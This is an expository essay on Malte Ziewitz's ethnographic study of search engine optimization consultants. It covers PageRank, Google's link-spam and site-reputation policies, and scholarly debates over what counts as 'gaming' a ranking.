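# Malte Ziewitz's ethnography of search engine optimization and "Rethinking gaming"

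## Search engine optimization and Ziewitz's fieldwork

Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of changing a website, or the links that point to it, so that the site ranks higher in a search engine's unpaid results. Some website owners do it themselves, and many hire consultants. *Outside the industry, nobody knows what we do* (2020), a study based on interviews with 15 German optimizers and content providers, describes SEO as a multi-billion-dollar industry and reports that scholars know little about its dealings with search companies, users and website owners.

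Malte Ziewitz, who works in science and technology studies at Cornell University, did fieldwork among search engine optimization (SEO) consultants in the United Kingdom. His article "Rethinking gaming: The ethical work of optimization in web search engines" appeared in *Social Studies of Science* in 2019. It is about the shifting line between good and bad optimization, and about accusations of "gaming the system," or adjusting to a measure in an illegitimate way to get a better score. The account below relies on the article's abstract rather than its full text, along with Ziewitz's remarks elsewhere about method and published discussions such as Kozlowska's *Rethinking Gaming* (2021), a summary by a sociologist then at Microsoft.

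### How links became worth acquiring

A search engine may find millions of pages that contain the words of a query, too many for anyone to read and compare. The search operator, meaning the company that runs the engine (here mostly Google), therefore needs a proxy for a page's worth, something a computer can measure. Google's founders, Brin and Page, chose links. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), which presented their prototype, explains that a link works much like a citation in an academic article, in that it shows someone thought the page worth pointing to.

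A plain count of links would be easy to inflate, since anyone can put up a thousand empty pages that all point to the same place. Brin and Page's measure, PageRank, gives a link more weight when it comes from a page that itself has a high score, and less when that page links to many others. For a page A with links from pages T1 to Tn, the formula is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

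where PR is a page's score, C is the number of links going out of it, and d is a constant that Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. The definition looks circular, because every score depends on other scores, but a computer can start from a guess and repeat the calculation until the numbers settle. Brin and Page also offered a picture of what the score means. Imagine a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links and now and then gets bored and starts again on a random page. The pages where this surfer turns up most often have the highest scores.

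Suppose two pages link to page A. The first has a score of 4 and two outgoing links, so it passes on 4/2 = 2. The second has a score of 1 and ten outgoing links, so it passes on 0.1. A's score is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 2.1, or about 1.94. The first link contributes 1.7 of that, as much as twenty links of the second kind. A's owner therefore has a reason to want another link like the first, and may be willing to ask, swap or pay for one. The formula has no term for whether someone gave the link freely or sold it.

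Brin and Page's engine also associated a link's clickable text with the page it pointed to, so a link reading "cheap flights" would help that page in searches for cheap flights.

In their 1998 paper on Google, Sergey Brin and Larry Page mentioned "numerous companies which specialize in manipulating search engines for profit" and complained that site owners abused any text that visitors could not see. They thought one variant of PageRank could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system," but manipulation continued. Google announced Panda in 2011, which was meant to favor original, high-quality content, and Penguin in 2012 to combat link spam. Both have since become part of its core ranking systems.

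Google's current guide to its ranking systems describes software that weighs many signals, including some AI that interprets the meaning of a query. PageRank has changed a great deal but is still part of the core systems. Google keeps the details secret. In *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important*, it gave spam as its reason for being "very careful about how much detail we reveal." PPC Land, in *Google's SEO hiring guide now flags third-party tool risks and AI advice* (2026), quoted a warning from Google that outside tools have no access to its internal ranking data and that any predictions they offer are their own. A consultant therefore works with a ranking system whose general principles are public but whose exact workings are secret and may soon change.

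### White hats and black hats

Much SEO work is fairly routine. Google's *Do you need an SEO?*, a page for people thinking of hiring a consultant, lists services that Google considers useful, such as reviewing a site's content and structure, giving technical advice on hosting or error pages, or finding out which words customers search for. According to Ziewitz's *Interrupting Platforms* (2026), clients include businesses, activists and individuals, and some clients want *not* to rank for a certain term. Clients pay the consultant for this work. Google accepts no payment for a place in its organic results, which are the search results that aren't advertisements.

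Search engine optimizers call methods that the search operator accepts "white hat" and methods that it forbids "black hat". White-hat methods include repairing a faulty redirect so that visitors and Google's software reach the right page, and rewriting a product page in the words that customers use. In its spam policies, Google prohibits buying links for the sake of ranking and hiding text from visitors, for instance by putting white words on a white background, which software can still read. The British agency Go Up uses "black hat" for spam tactics of any kind.

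"Grey-hat" covers techniques between white-hat and black-hat, and Google's rules leave a fair number there. The company objects to "excessive" link exchanges but doesn't say how many is excessive. It accepts paid links as a normal part of advertising, provided that the page's code marks them as sponsored or tells Google not to count them, so whether a paid link breaks the rules can depend on a few characters that visitors don't see. Google also reserves the right to act against spam practices that its policies don't list. The terms "white-hat" and "black-hat" therefore describe whether the search engine's operator approves of a technique, which is separate from whether it harms searchers, though the two often coincide.

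Google enforces its rules with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. An offending site may drop in the results or disappear from them, and the client bears the loss. In 2004, Google was already telling website owners that they were responsible for the actions of any company they hired. Its advice page that year, *Search Engine Optimizers*, opened with a testimonial from Frank, the owner of a limousine company, who had resisted emails from linking programs for nearly a year before joining one. The program used hidden links, and Google removed his site from its index within a week.

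On the same page the company acknowledged that many consultants did useful work, but blamed "a few unethical SEOs" for harming the industry's reputation. It softened its tone somewhat when it rewrote its advice in June 2008. In *What are your SEO recommendations?* (2008), Google explained that the previous version had concentrated on scams and left out many of the valuable services that a helpful consultant can provide. Google wants some of what consultants do and punishes the rest, and it decides which practices are acceptable.

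### Ziewitz's question

Ziewitz came to SEO through a broader interest in ratings. Before his doctorate at Oxford, he studied law in Hamburg and took a master's degree in public administration at Harvard, according to UC Irvine's *Malte Ziewitz*. His 2012 thesis, *Evaluation as Governance*, dealt with reviewing, rating and ranking on the web. In a biographical note from his student years, Ziewitz named healthcare and SEO as its two settings. For the healthcare part, he followed patients' online comments about British hospitals from the beds and living rooms where people wrote them, through a website's database and moderation system, and back to hospital wards and offices.

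After a postdoctoral position at New York University, he moved to Cornell. There, as Harrington noted in *Malte Ziewitz Bio* (2021), he has directed the Digital Due Process Clinic, a research program that helps ordinary people understand and challenge automated scoring systems. He has also studied people trying to repair their credit scores. Both projects focus more on the people who have to live with a score than on the mathematics that produces it.

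"A Not Quite Random Walk" (2017), one of Ziewitz's better-known pieces, shows the approach on a small scale. Ziewitz and a companion walked around Oxford, using a few simple rules to decide which way to go at each intersection. They kept running into situations that nobody had foreseen, and had to interpret and modify the rules to keep going. They also found that apparently neutral rules could create ethical dilemmas. The article won a prize from a section of the American Sociological Association. In ASA EMCA's *2020 EMCA Best Paper Award* (2020), the jury praised the article, saying that it "opens the black box of the algorithm and puts people inside."

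"Rethinking gaming" begins with a bind faced by people who are subject to a measure. They have a strong incentive to respond to it, because a good score brings rewards, but if they respond too much, the operator may flag them and penalize them for trying to game the system. The usual justification for the penalty is that measures work best when they capture people as they usually are, not as they intend to be. Website owners who do nothing lose ground to competitors who are optimizing, but those who do too much risk a penalty. Ziewitz asks how consultants find a way between these two risks. He calls what they do ethical work, meaning the practical effort of coping with moral ambiguity and being seen to act properly.

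### What fieldwork can and cannot show

In ethnography, a researcher spends a long time among a group of people, watches what they do, often joins in, and writes about how their world works. In a conversation that Burkhardt, van Geenen and colleagues included in *Interrogating Datafication* (2022), Ziewitz said his supervisor had taught him to become an insider while remaining an outsider, and to use the contrast to notice what people in the setting take for granted. The introduction to the conversation lists "the mundane work within a search engine optimization company" among the four participants' research subjects, and Ziewitz is the participant who studies SEO.

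The method suits this trade unusually well. Scholars cannot examine Google's ranking system directly, and neither can SEO consultants, who have to make decisions about it every working day anyway. Ivanova (2025), in *Algorithmic Labor As a Game*, likewise describes SEO specialists as people who must navigate the uncertainties of a market that Google's algorithms help to shape. These consultants are already investigating the search engine in their own way and for their own purposes. Ziewitz suggests studying search engines by studying, and studying *with*, the people who study them, among whom he includes website owners, search marketers, users, engineers and regulators. Anthropologists call this para-ethnography because it treats informants as fellow inquirers.

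Fieldwork can also reveal what consultants might not tell a stranger. In an interview, a consultant can recite Google's rules and claim to follow them, but a researcher who stays around may see what happens when a rule is vague or a client wants results faster than the rules allow.

Ziewitz treats people's reactions to him as data about the field. He recalled that some of the people he has studied over the years expected him to run statistical analyses for them, while others felt obliged to explain what a URL is and would not trust him with a screenshot.

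Fieldwork of this sort cannot establish how common a practice is. Measuring the share of British consultants who buy links would require a sample drawn from the whole industry, and those who break the rules have good reason to stay out of it. Fieldwork with consultants also cannot show whether optimization makes search results better or worse, because that would require comparing the results searchers get with and without optimization.

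Ziewitz is relaxed about the first of these limits. "Ethnography does not scale well," he said in the same conversation, and he doubted that a more complete picture of a setting is always desirable or even possible. He proposed "an ethnography of ones" in place of an ethnography of thousands. This seems right for his own question, because a few closely observed cases may show how people reason about what is acceptable better than a thousand questionnaires would. This approach is less useful to a Google engineer who wants to know how much link buying goes on.

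### Loopholes and chatbots

In *The labor of search engine evaluation*, Meisner, Duffy and Ziewitz (2024) turned to the work of evaluating search engines. In his 2026 conference paper, *Interrupting Platforms*, Ziewitz returns to the consultants and asks what part loopholes have played in the development of Google Search. The abstract outlines a program of work, so its claims are best read as proposals.

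Ziewitz takes his central image from the French philosopher Michel Serres, who wrote about parasites as guests who interrupt a feast. He casts SEO consultants as "uninvited guests" who have played a crucial role in both maintaining and subverting Google Search. He suggests that consultants and Google have organized their relationship around the idea of a loophole. He proposes to trace several "parasitic operations" over time, which he calls analysis, paralysis and catalysis.

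Google's record makes the double role plausible. Consultants who give sound technical advice make websites easier for Google to read, and Google tells site owners that such help is worth having. Link sellers manipulated links, one of Google's original ranking signals, and Google built Penguin to fight link spam. The paper would need historical evidence to show how much of the search engine's development came about in this way.

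Ziewitz extends the project to chatbots, where clients now also want to appear. Google has already begun sorting the methods for this into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in its search engine, while its advice on hiring consultants lists "optimizing for generative AI" among the useful things they can do. Consultants sell such services as "answer engine optimization" (AEO) or "generative engine optimization" (GEO). In August 2025, John Mueller of Google warned that aggressive promotion of the new acronyms may be a sign of spam, and in a May 2026 guide quoted by PPC Land, Google said that this work is "still SEO."

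## Ethical work: how consultants tell good optimization from bad

A consultant has to decide where improving a website ends and manipulating its ranking begins, often without knowing how Google will treat the result. Ziewitz calls dealing with this problem ethical work. In "Rethinking gaming," he describes consultants who "artfully arrange themselves" to cope with moral ambiguities that the search operator has "provoked and delegated."

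Google provokes the ambiguity by rewarding optimization up to a point that it leaves vague and sometimes moves. It delegates the ambiguity by leaving consultants to judge particular cases, which also passes them and their clients the risk of error. Consultants respond by arranging their conduct so that it counts as proper. Ziewitz concludes that the ethics of optimization has become "a site of governance and contestation." This means Google can steer an industry it doesn't employ by influencing what passes for decent conduct there, and other people can dispute its view.

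Anyone can check the early steps of this argument against Google's published rules. The claim about how consultants respond depends on the fieldwork.

### Ethics as a practical accomplishment

Ziewitz builds on studies that treat ethics as a "practical accomplishment," something people bring about through what they do. "Accomplishment" is not a term of praise here. A line at a bus stop is an accomplishment in this sense because it exists only as long as people stand in a way that shows who is next.

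The approach goes back to the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make sense of what they are doing and make it sensible to others. Garfinkel came up with the name in the 1950s while studying jurors. They had no training in law or science, yet they had to separate fact from opinion and reach a verdict that others would accept as proper. Garfinkel wanted to know how they managed this, not whether the verdict was right.

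Garfinkel sometimes exposed this kind of work by disturbing a routine, for instance by having students behave like lodgers in their own family homes. Ziewitz's walk around Oxford in "A Not Quite Random Walk" was a similar exercise. The walkers could change their rules when they got stuck without being punished, whereas SEO consultants work under rules that someone else writes, changes and enforces.

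### Rules, theories and codes

Obeying the rules is only part of ethical work. A 2019 essay in Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, quoted a definition of ethical SEO as using techniques that search engines consider acceptable. The essay then noted that two search engines could have conflicting rules, and a website owner with only one site could not follow both.

It also described a case in which Google's rules would be little help in judging whether the optimization was good. TurboTax, an American tax service, had added code that told search engines not to list the page where people on low incomes could file their taxes for free. Some people who qualified ended up paying. Google lets site owners keep pages out of its results, and its spam policies tell them to do so for certain kinds of content. Those policies don't forbid a company from hiding its own free product, but American lawmakers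 challenged TurboTax for doing so.

Ethical work is also different from holding a moral theory, since a consultant without one may still owe the client an answer. The essay borrowed two questions from Immanuel Kant, one of which is whether you could rationally want everyone to act as you propose to. Buying links does badly on that test because if everyone did it, search engines could learn nothing about a page's worth from links, and there would be no point in buying any. The test is less helpful with two neighboring shops that link to each other, since everyone could do that without much harm.

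A professional code is a written standard, usually from a professional body that can discipline members for breaking it. Nobody needs a license to sell SEO, and consultants most fear the judgment of Google, which isn't their professional body. Even with a code, consultants would still need to do ethical work. Lawyers have detailed codes and still have to work out whether a particular client presents a conflict of interest.

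### Four ways to get a link

Suppose, in an example that doesn't come from Ziewitz's fieldwork, that a shop in Leeds sells walking boots and its consultant wants a popular hiking blog to link to the shop.

If the blogger buys a pair, likes them and links to the shop, nobody would object. The consultant could try to prompt such a link by sending the blogger a free pair. Google's definition of link spam includes sending someone a product "in exchange for" a write-up with a link. A gift without conditions might therefore be acceptable, although the blogger may feel obliged to link anyway.

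The shop could also trade links with a nearby guesthouse, and hikers may well find both links useful. Besides "excessive" exchanges, Google objects to partner pages that exist only for cross-linking. A page of sixty partners, including several dentists, probably fits that description, but a page of six local businesses is harder to judge. Kozlowska asks whether trading links might be acceptable where paying for them is not, and whether a struggling small business may do what a big retailer like J.C. Penney may not. Google demoted J.C. Penney in 2011 over irrelevant pages that linked to it, but its published rules on links do not distinguish between businesses by size. Kozlowska puts these questions to software developers, so they are not findings about British consultants.

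If the shop pays the blog £200 for a link, Google's rules require a "sponsored" or similar mark in the page's code. That mark protects Google's rankings but doesn't inform readers, who can't see it. A visible "advertisement" label would be honest toward readers, but without the mark in the code, the link would still break Google's rules. The client may also ask why it should pay for a link that won't help its ranking when a competitor is buying unmarked ones.

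Finally, the consultant could write an article about preventing blisters and offer it to the blog for free, with a link to the shop. Google's list of link spam includes guest posts with "optimized anchor text," meaning clickable words chosen to match what people search for. Its example is a clumsy paragraph about weddings that mentions rings, flowers and a dress. So linking the shop's name is probably safer than linking the words "cheap walking boots." The number of blogs would also matter, because one good article on one blog looks very different from lightly reworded versions of it on forty.

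Whether a link counts as spam depends largely on why someone created it. In a May 2024 version of its rules, Google said that any links "intended to manipulate rankings" might count as spam. The current definition covers links created "primarily" for that purpose, which leaves more room for mixed motives. It also puts consultants in an odd position, because their job is to raise rankings and any link they ask for has that purpose among others.

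The consultant could decide by asking whether the shop would want the link even if search engines didn't exist, because hikers might click on it and buy boots. The consultant could then choose blogs with real readers and record why each link was worth having. Ethical work in Ziewitz's sense would include choosing such a test, applying it and being ready to explain the result to a client or to Google.

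### The word "organic"

Some of this moral sorting happens in the trade's vocabulary. In *Organic Search*, Jobin and Ziewitz collected its farming metaphors: networks of sites that link to one another are "link farms," links built to improve a ranking may be "unnatural," and dead links suffer from "link rot." Google was already using the word "organic" in its 2010 guide to SEO.

The word "organic" sets unpaid results apart from advertisements, which lets Google sell space at the top of the page while saying that nobody can pay for influence over the rest. Jobin and Ziewitz argue that it also divides two kinds of paid expert. Specialists in search advertising get dashboards, help forums and plenty of data from Google. SEO consultants work in what Jobin and Ziewitz call a "moral grey zone," with guidelines that are mostly generic and selectively enforced. They must work out which changes to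 a site remain "organic" and which count as manipulation.

Software calculates "organic" search results, and many of the sites near the top have had help, but the word suggests that the results grew by themselves. A consultant whose work is too obvious may therefore seem to have done something unnatural, even if the work was useful. The essay is short and relies mainly on Google's own documents and the trade's vocabulary, so it is better evidence of what the word makes possible than of how often consultants think in these terms.

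Searchers seem to take little part in this. Jobin and Ziewitz cite a study from the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences in which only 1.3 percent of participants correctly identified the ads and organic results on five screenshots. They also found that Google's long public guide to how search works used the word "organic" only once.

### Other studies of the trade

Schultheiß and Lewandowski's interviews in *Outside the industry, nobody knows what we do* support this. They asked 15 German participants, including online journalists, what they thought of SEO and how they believed users saw it. The interviewees considered SEO necessary for visibility, and content providers and optimizers had come to depend on each other. They also thought SEO was largely unknown to users. The sample is small, and this is evidence only of what professionals believe about users. But if they are right, users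 rarely judge a consultant's conduct, even though their search results are at stake. Google, clients and other consultants are much more likely to do so.

The SEO specialists Ivanova interviewed in Germany and Switzerland gave a more cheerful account of their work. They felt able to influence results by studying Google's algorithms and planning around them, and they described the work as a game, a passion or even a hobby. But Ivanova sees a downside, because specialists who experience the work as play spend their free time learning new skills without pay, which benefits their employers.

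In Ivanova's study, "game" means an absorbing contest and doesn't imply cheating, although an outsider might describe the same behavior as gaming the system. Her findings also suggest that some of the work of keeping optimization acceptable is unpaid, if consultants keep up with Google's frequent rule changes in the evening. This is easy to miss in Ziewitz's argument. Neither study set out to test Ziewitz's idea, and both relied on interviews, so they are better evidence of how people in the trade describe their work than of how they handle doubtful cases.

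### A rule that stops at a border

A current dispute shows that the line between good and bad optimization can change. Many publishers carry material that another company supplies, such as coupon pages or product reviews that earn a commission. Google generally assumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of the site, so a coupon company can gain by placing its pages on a newspaper's website. The trade calls this "parasite SEO." Google introduced a policy against the practice in March 2024 and widened the policy that November, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*.

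Google has drawn the boundary in different places. Search Engine Land's *Google updates its spam policies document* reported on an early wording in which "close oversight or involvement" by the host meant that its own staff, or freelancers working for them, produced unique content, as opposed to the host working with third parties. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) told publishers that moving an offending page to another established site might create the same problem there, while moving it to a new domain with no reputation was much less risky.

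Under its current policy, Google judges whether outside material appears on a site "mainly because of" the ranking signals the site has already earned. Its reviewers consider the material's design, quality and stated authorship, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is necessary or sufficient. Google says it probably wouldn't act against a coupon section that a publisher runs with a specialist company, if the section is well integrated and the publisher takes editorial responsibility for it. It says it probably would act against an unsigned article promoting CBD oils if a business publication had copied it from a marketplace and readers couldn't reach it from the site's menus.

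A consultant who looks after a coupon section now has good reason to add an editor's name, give readers a way to complain and select the offers. These changes may well improve the section, and they also supply the evidence a reviewer would look for. Even the consultant would find it hard to say whether improving the section or satisfying the reviewer came first.

After the German media company ActMeraki and others complained, the European Commission opened an inquiry in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restrains the largest technology platforms. Eunews (2025) reported that the Commission was concerned Google's policy was hurting a normal and legitimate way for publishers to earn money. Google called the inquiry "misguided" and "without merit," The Current reported. A company that breaches the law can be fined up to 10 percent of its global annual revenue.

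Google made a partial concession. Since August 30, 2026, penalties that its reviewers impose under the policy have affected only what people see outside the European Economic Area (the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). For users inside the EEA, Google may instead treat the section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks independently, according to its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). The practical difference may be small. In *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, Rijo (2026) compares the European method to withdrawing a subsidy and notes that a coupon section on a newspaper's site might end up in much the same position either way.

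The European Commission and Google disagree about what happened. The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), a Reuters story, quoted a Commission spokesman who welcomed the "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers." Google says it has adjusted its enforcement and remains committed to the policy. *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, took Google's side and gave the example of a reputable medical site that hosts a poor page about online casinos. The spokesman said the Commission would monitor how Google applies the new version, so the dispute may not be over.

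The United Kingdom, where Ziewitz did his fieldwork, is outside the EEA. A British consultant may now find that Google has demoted a client's coupon section for readers in London but not for readers in Dublin, even though the page and the motives behind it are the same.

This is governance and contestation on a much larger scale than a consultant's office. It also shows how unequal the contest can be. Changing Google's enforcement in one region took complaints from publishers and the prospect of an enormous fine, leverage that the boot shop in Leeds does not have.

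### Optimizing for AI answers

Google (2026) announced its guide to optimizing for AI-written answers on May 15. Search Engine Roundtable's *June 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) lists the extension of Google's spam policies to AI responses among its news from May.

In the guide, Google encourages first-hand knowledge and would rather see a homebuyer's account of skipping the inspection than "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers." It says site owners can ignore some popular advice, such as creating special text files for AI systems or breaking articles into tiny pieces. Google considers those methods useless for Google Search, but it doesn't call them wrong.

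Other methods are harder to classify as good or bad. When someone asks how to fix a weedy lawn, Google's AI may also search for related questions, such as how to remove weeds without chemicals. A garden center could write a page on chemical-free weeding because its customers keep asking about it. But writing a separate page for every related question violates Google's policy on mass-produced content if the garden center does it "primarily to manipulate" the results. The consultant again has to decide whether the main purpose is to help customers or to manipulate the results.

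Recommendations on forums and blogs raise a newer problem, because AI answers can draw on them even without a link. Google says in the guide that seeking "inauthentic" mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem," which sounds more like advice than a ban, but its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI responses in general. Marking a paid link as "sponsored" is the usual remedy, but it doesn't work for a plain mention because the mark attaches to a link. A consultant might reasonably wonder whether it is all right to ask happy customers to post about their boots, and whether offering them a discount changes the answer.

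### Ethics or risk management?

A skeptic could say that "ethical work" is a flattering name for risk management. A consultant who refuses to buy links may simply fear a penalty, and one who buys them may say that everybody does it. This objection has some merit, since Ziewitz himself starts from a conflict of incentives, and consultants have commercial reasons to appear respectable. Some of what they tell a researcher, or themselves, is bound to be self-justification.

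But Ziewitz uses "ethical work" to describe how conduct comes to count as ethical among the people concerned. He doesn't judge whether it is ethical, so self-justification is part of what he studies. Ethnomethodologists call this stance "indifference," meaning that they examine how people use reasons and set aside whether those reasons are good. Garfinkel, for example, could explain how jurors reached a verdict without saying whether the defendant was guilty.

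Risk management also covers only part of the consultant's problem. Suppose an unmarked paid link would bring in £1,000 of extra profit, with a 5 percent chance of a penalty that costs £10,000. The expected gain is £1,000 − 0.05 × £10,000 = £500, so a consultant who cared only about expected profit would buy the link. This calculation leaves out whether the client, who would bear the loss, has agreed to the gamble, and whether the link misleads anyone. And because Google judges links partly by their purpose, even a purely self-interested consultant needs to explain his motives in a way other people will accept.

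Ziewitz can use the concept of ethical work to explain how a bought link comes to seem acceptable or shameful, but his description alone doesn't establish whether buying it was wrong. Someone who wants to know whether the shop in Leeds wronged its competitors would need another standard, such as whether hikers end up with worse boots.

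## What it means to game a ranking

People who accuse a website of gaming the system apply a stricter standard. They usually argue that a measure is most useful when it shows people or websites as they normally are, and that anyone who adjusts to it on purpose makes it less accurate. They therefore consider adjusting a kind of cheating, which they think the operator should deter with penalties or by keeping the workings of the measure secret.

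The argument works well for a child who holds a thermometer against a lamp to get a day off school. The reading goes up although the child has no fever, and the parent knows less than before. But a website has no comparable natural state, because its owner built it for other people to find, and Google publishes advice on how to make that easier. A shop that repairs its broken pages because Google prefers working ones has deliberately adjusted to the ranking, and searchers are better off.

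Ziewitz mainly questions the inference that someone who adjusts to a ranking is cheating. If the ranking's operator invites some adjustments, forbids others and leaves the boundary vague, adjusting doesn't by itself show that someone cheated. According to Kozlowska's summary, he wants designers, engineers and policymakers to give up the simple picture of good and bad users and treat ethical work as an "integral feature" of dealing with systems that score people.

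An operator can still deter a practice without calling it cheating, just as a city can ban parking on a narrow street without thinking badly of drivers. Google can ignore links that give it no useful information, and the site then loses only the advantage it gained from them. Ranking the site lower than it would have been without the links is a punishment and needs a stronger justification.

### J.C. Penney's links

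In February 2011, The New York Times reported that many irrelevant pages linked to the website of J.C. Penney, an American department store chain. The links had helped the site rank high in Google's organic results just before the holiday shopping season. In response, Google temporarily lowered the site's ranking by a substantial amount.

If there are clear cases of gaming, J.C. Penney's is one. According to Weintraub (2011), in *J.C. Penney gets busted juicing its Google results*, the company had bought and traded links on unrelated sites. Such links don't indicate whether a store is any good.

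People still disagreed about whom to blame. Weintraub pointed to a "shady SEO firm" that the retailer had apparently hired, and was surprised that such a well-known brand was involved, since most companies that do this have little to lose. The Week's *J.C. Penney's 'tawdry' search scam* collected other opinions. Fred Oliveira defended Google, saying that any automatic system for finding content will attract people who try to game it. Matt Rosoff of Business Insider said that tens of thousands of sites were doing the same thing, including The New York Times. The newspaper had printed its exposé as "The Dirty Little Secrets of Search," but the title on its website began with "Search Optimization."

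The two practices in the joke are quite different. A headline with the words people search for helps them see what the article is about, while a link from an unrelated page gives them no information about the store. Rosoff could group the two because "optimization" covers so much, which supports Ziewitz. But most people could easily tell them apart, so some cases are clear even without a settled line.

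### Santorum's "Google problem"

The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie examined a harder case in *Algorithmically recognizable* (2017). In a 2003 interview, the US senator Rick Santorum likened homosexuality to adultery, polygamy and incest. The sex columnist Dan Savage responded by asking readers to propose a new meaning for the senator's surname. They sent in more than 3,000 suggestions, and Savage put the obscene winner on a website. Readers, bloggers and journalists linked to the site, which soon became Google's top result for "santorum," above the senator's own site, and stayed there for most of a decade.

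Savage's supporters were coordinating to affect what other people saw. They were also real people expressing a political opinion. News reports and late-night comedians then drew more attention to the site, and even a disapproving article could lead readers to search for it.

In September 2011, while running for president, Santorum asked Google to remove the site. Google refused, saying that its results reflected what was on the web. Its head of global communications added that some people evidently found the site the best answer, since they clicked on it or linked to it. This reasoning is partly circular, because ranking first itself brings a page clicks.

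The site dropped off the first page in late February 2012, around the time Google announced 40 changes to its search system. A Google representative told the search journalist Danny Sullivan that changes to SafeSearch, its existing filter for adult content, had caused the drop. Other observers suspected that Google had begun to favor official pages, and Gillespie also considers its spam filter a possible cause. He doubts that Google singled out Savage's site, but he points out that general changes also involve political choices, such as a preference for official pages, which helps a senator more than the senator's critics.

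Gillespie calls the distinction between "genuine" participation and coordinated gaming false. Many ordinary activities, such as asking readers to link or sending a post to friends, fall between a stranger's spontaneous link and outright link spam. He also suggests that Santorum's original remark was a bid for attention from television and newspapers, much as Savage's site was a bid for attention from Google.

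He is right that coordination alone doesn't make a link illegitimate. If it did, a charity that asked its supporters to link to an appeal would be spamming. But a distinction can be useful even when many cases are borderline, and J.C. Penney's links were far from borderline. Savage's site is harder to judge because people disagreed about what a search for "santorum" ought to find. Some searchers wanted to know about the candidate, and others had heard about the joke.

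### Goodhart's law and reactivity

Gaming is different from Goodhart's law, though the two are easy to confuse. In its popular form, the law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It describes what happens to the measure, and can hold even when nobody cheats. Suppose a search engine favored long articles because well-researched ones tend to be long. Writers might sincerely conclude that readers like length and pad everything they wrote. Length would then stop being a sign of research.

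Reactivity means that people change what they do because they are being measured. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied it in their 2007 work on American law school rankings. Hunt recounts in *Agents in the Field Series #4* that administrators knew the rankings distorted their schools' missions but felt forced to respond, because the rankings affected student applications, faculty recruitment and prestige. SEO consultants would recognize this pressure to respond to a ranking.

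A law school that gives more scholarships to applicants with high test scores because a ranking counts those scores is reacting to the ranking, but whether it is gaming the ranking is debatable. A school that reports false scores is gaming the ranking by almost anyone's standard. Calling reactivity "gaming" adds the accusation that the school had no business responding that way.

### A test based on proxies

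In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), the law professors Cofone and Strandburg offer a way to tell when an accusation of gaming is justified. An employer can't see how well an applicant will do the job, so it uses experience or test scores as proxies. A person games such a system by improving their chance of a favorable decision without improving the qualities that are supposed to earn it. A borrower who starts paying on time because she learns that it raises her credit score is acting strategically, but Cofone and Strandburg don't count this as gaming because she is also becoming a better credit risk.

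Gaming requires a proxy that is only loosely related to what matters and that people can change with reasonable effort. An applicant who learns that an employer prefers tall people for stocking shelves can't become taller. An employee who wants a promotion can easily promise to work hard, so the employer learns very little from the promise. It learns more from several weeks of hard work, although the employee may slack off afterward.

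The best proxies are much easier to obtain for people who have the desired quality than for people who don't. Links can work this way when site owners give them freely, because a shop that sells excellent boots will probably attract more links than a shop that sells bad ones. Once links are for sale, both shops can buy them for the same £200.

Suppose Google gives two boot shops scores of 8 and 6, which match how useful each shop is to hikers. If the worse shop buys links worth 3 points, it rises to 9 and hikers see it first. The better shop may then buy links too and rise to 11. The original order returns, but both shops have spent money and their scores no longer match their usefulness.

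Suppose the better shop is new and has a score of only 5 because few people have heard of it. Buying the same links would raise it to 8, and hikers would benefit. Cofone and Strandburg allow that fooling an algorithm can correct its mistake, as when job applicants change their names to avoid a biased screening system. The new shop's bought links are harder to defend, because Google can't easily tell that this buyer deserves them, and every sale makes links in general less trustworthy.

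Critics of Ziewitz's position can use this test to make the serious objection that some manipulation harms searchers whatever anyone calls it. Gillespie describes how the white supremacist group Stormfront acquired the web address martinlutherking.org in 1999 and published a slanderous profile of King that looked like an encyclopedia entry. For years it was Google's top result for "Martin Luther King Jr." A student who trusted the page would have been misled just as badly if Google had approved of everything Stormfront did to promote it.

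The test also doesn't depend on the search operator's opinion. Google could forbid a harmless practice or permit a harmful one, and someone using the test could say so. Ziewitz's description of ethical work can't settle such questions, including whether J.C. Penney's customers got worse results. They may not have, since a big department store is a reasonable result for someone shopping for clothes, even if the links that put it there were worthless as evidence.

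The proxy test has a weakness too, because it requires some agreement about what the proxy stands for. A lender can eventually check whether a borrower repaid the loan, but no later event will show which result should have come first for "santorum." People who disagree about the purpose of a ranking can agree on all the facts and still disagree about who gamed it. Ziewitz's approach is more helpful in such cases because it focuses on how people argue for their side and whose view prevails.

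Cofone and Strandburg think that companies and governments exaggerate the danger of gaming when they want to keep their algorithms secret. Many modern systems combine so many features that knowing a few of them doesn't help much in gaming them. Search may be an exception because its ranking signals are far easier to fake than those in a credit score. Cofone and Strandburg quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who consider gaming a real concern for search engines because someone could build link farms if the ranking signals became public.

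### Platform paternalism

In a 2019 article, Caitlin Petre, Brooke Erin Duffy and Emily Hund examined who draws the line between gaming and acting strategically. They analyzed news articles and the guidelines of Google, Facebook and Instagram. In Rutgers University's *Platforms Can't Settle on Appropriate Engagement-Boosting Practices*, Petre said that the companies' lines are blurry, yet public discussion treats people on the wrong side as "cheaters" and even criminals. The companies appear as neutral umpires, although they decide according to what is best for their business. The three researchers call this "platform paternalism."

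Ziewitz also holds that the search operator provokes the ambiguity that consultants have to deal with. But he describes an arrangement, while Petre and her colleagues fault the companies and propose a remedy. In AdExchanger's *Why Google, Facebook and Instagram are being hypocritical*, Petre said that the image of benevolent platforms and deviant users obscures the fact that the platforms mainly protect their own financial interests. The researchers want a wider range of people who make online content to have a say in the decisions.

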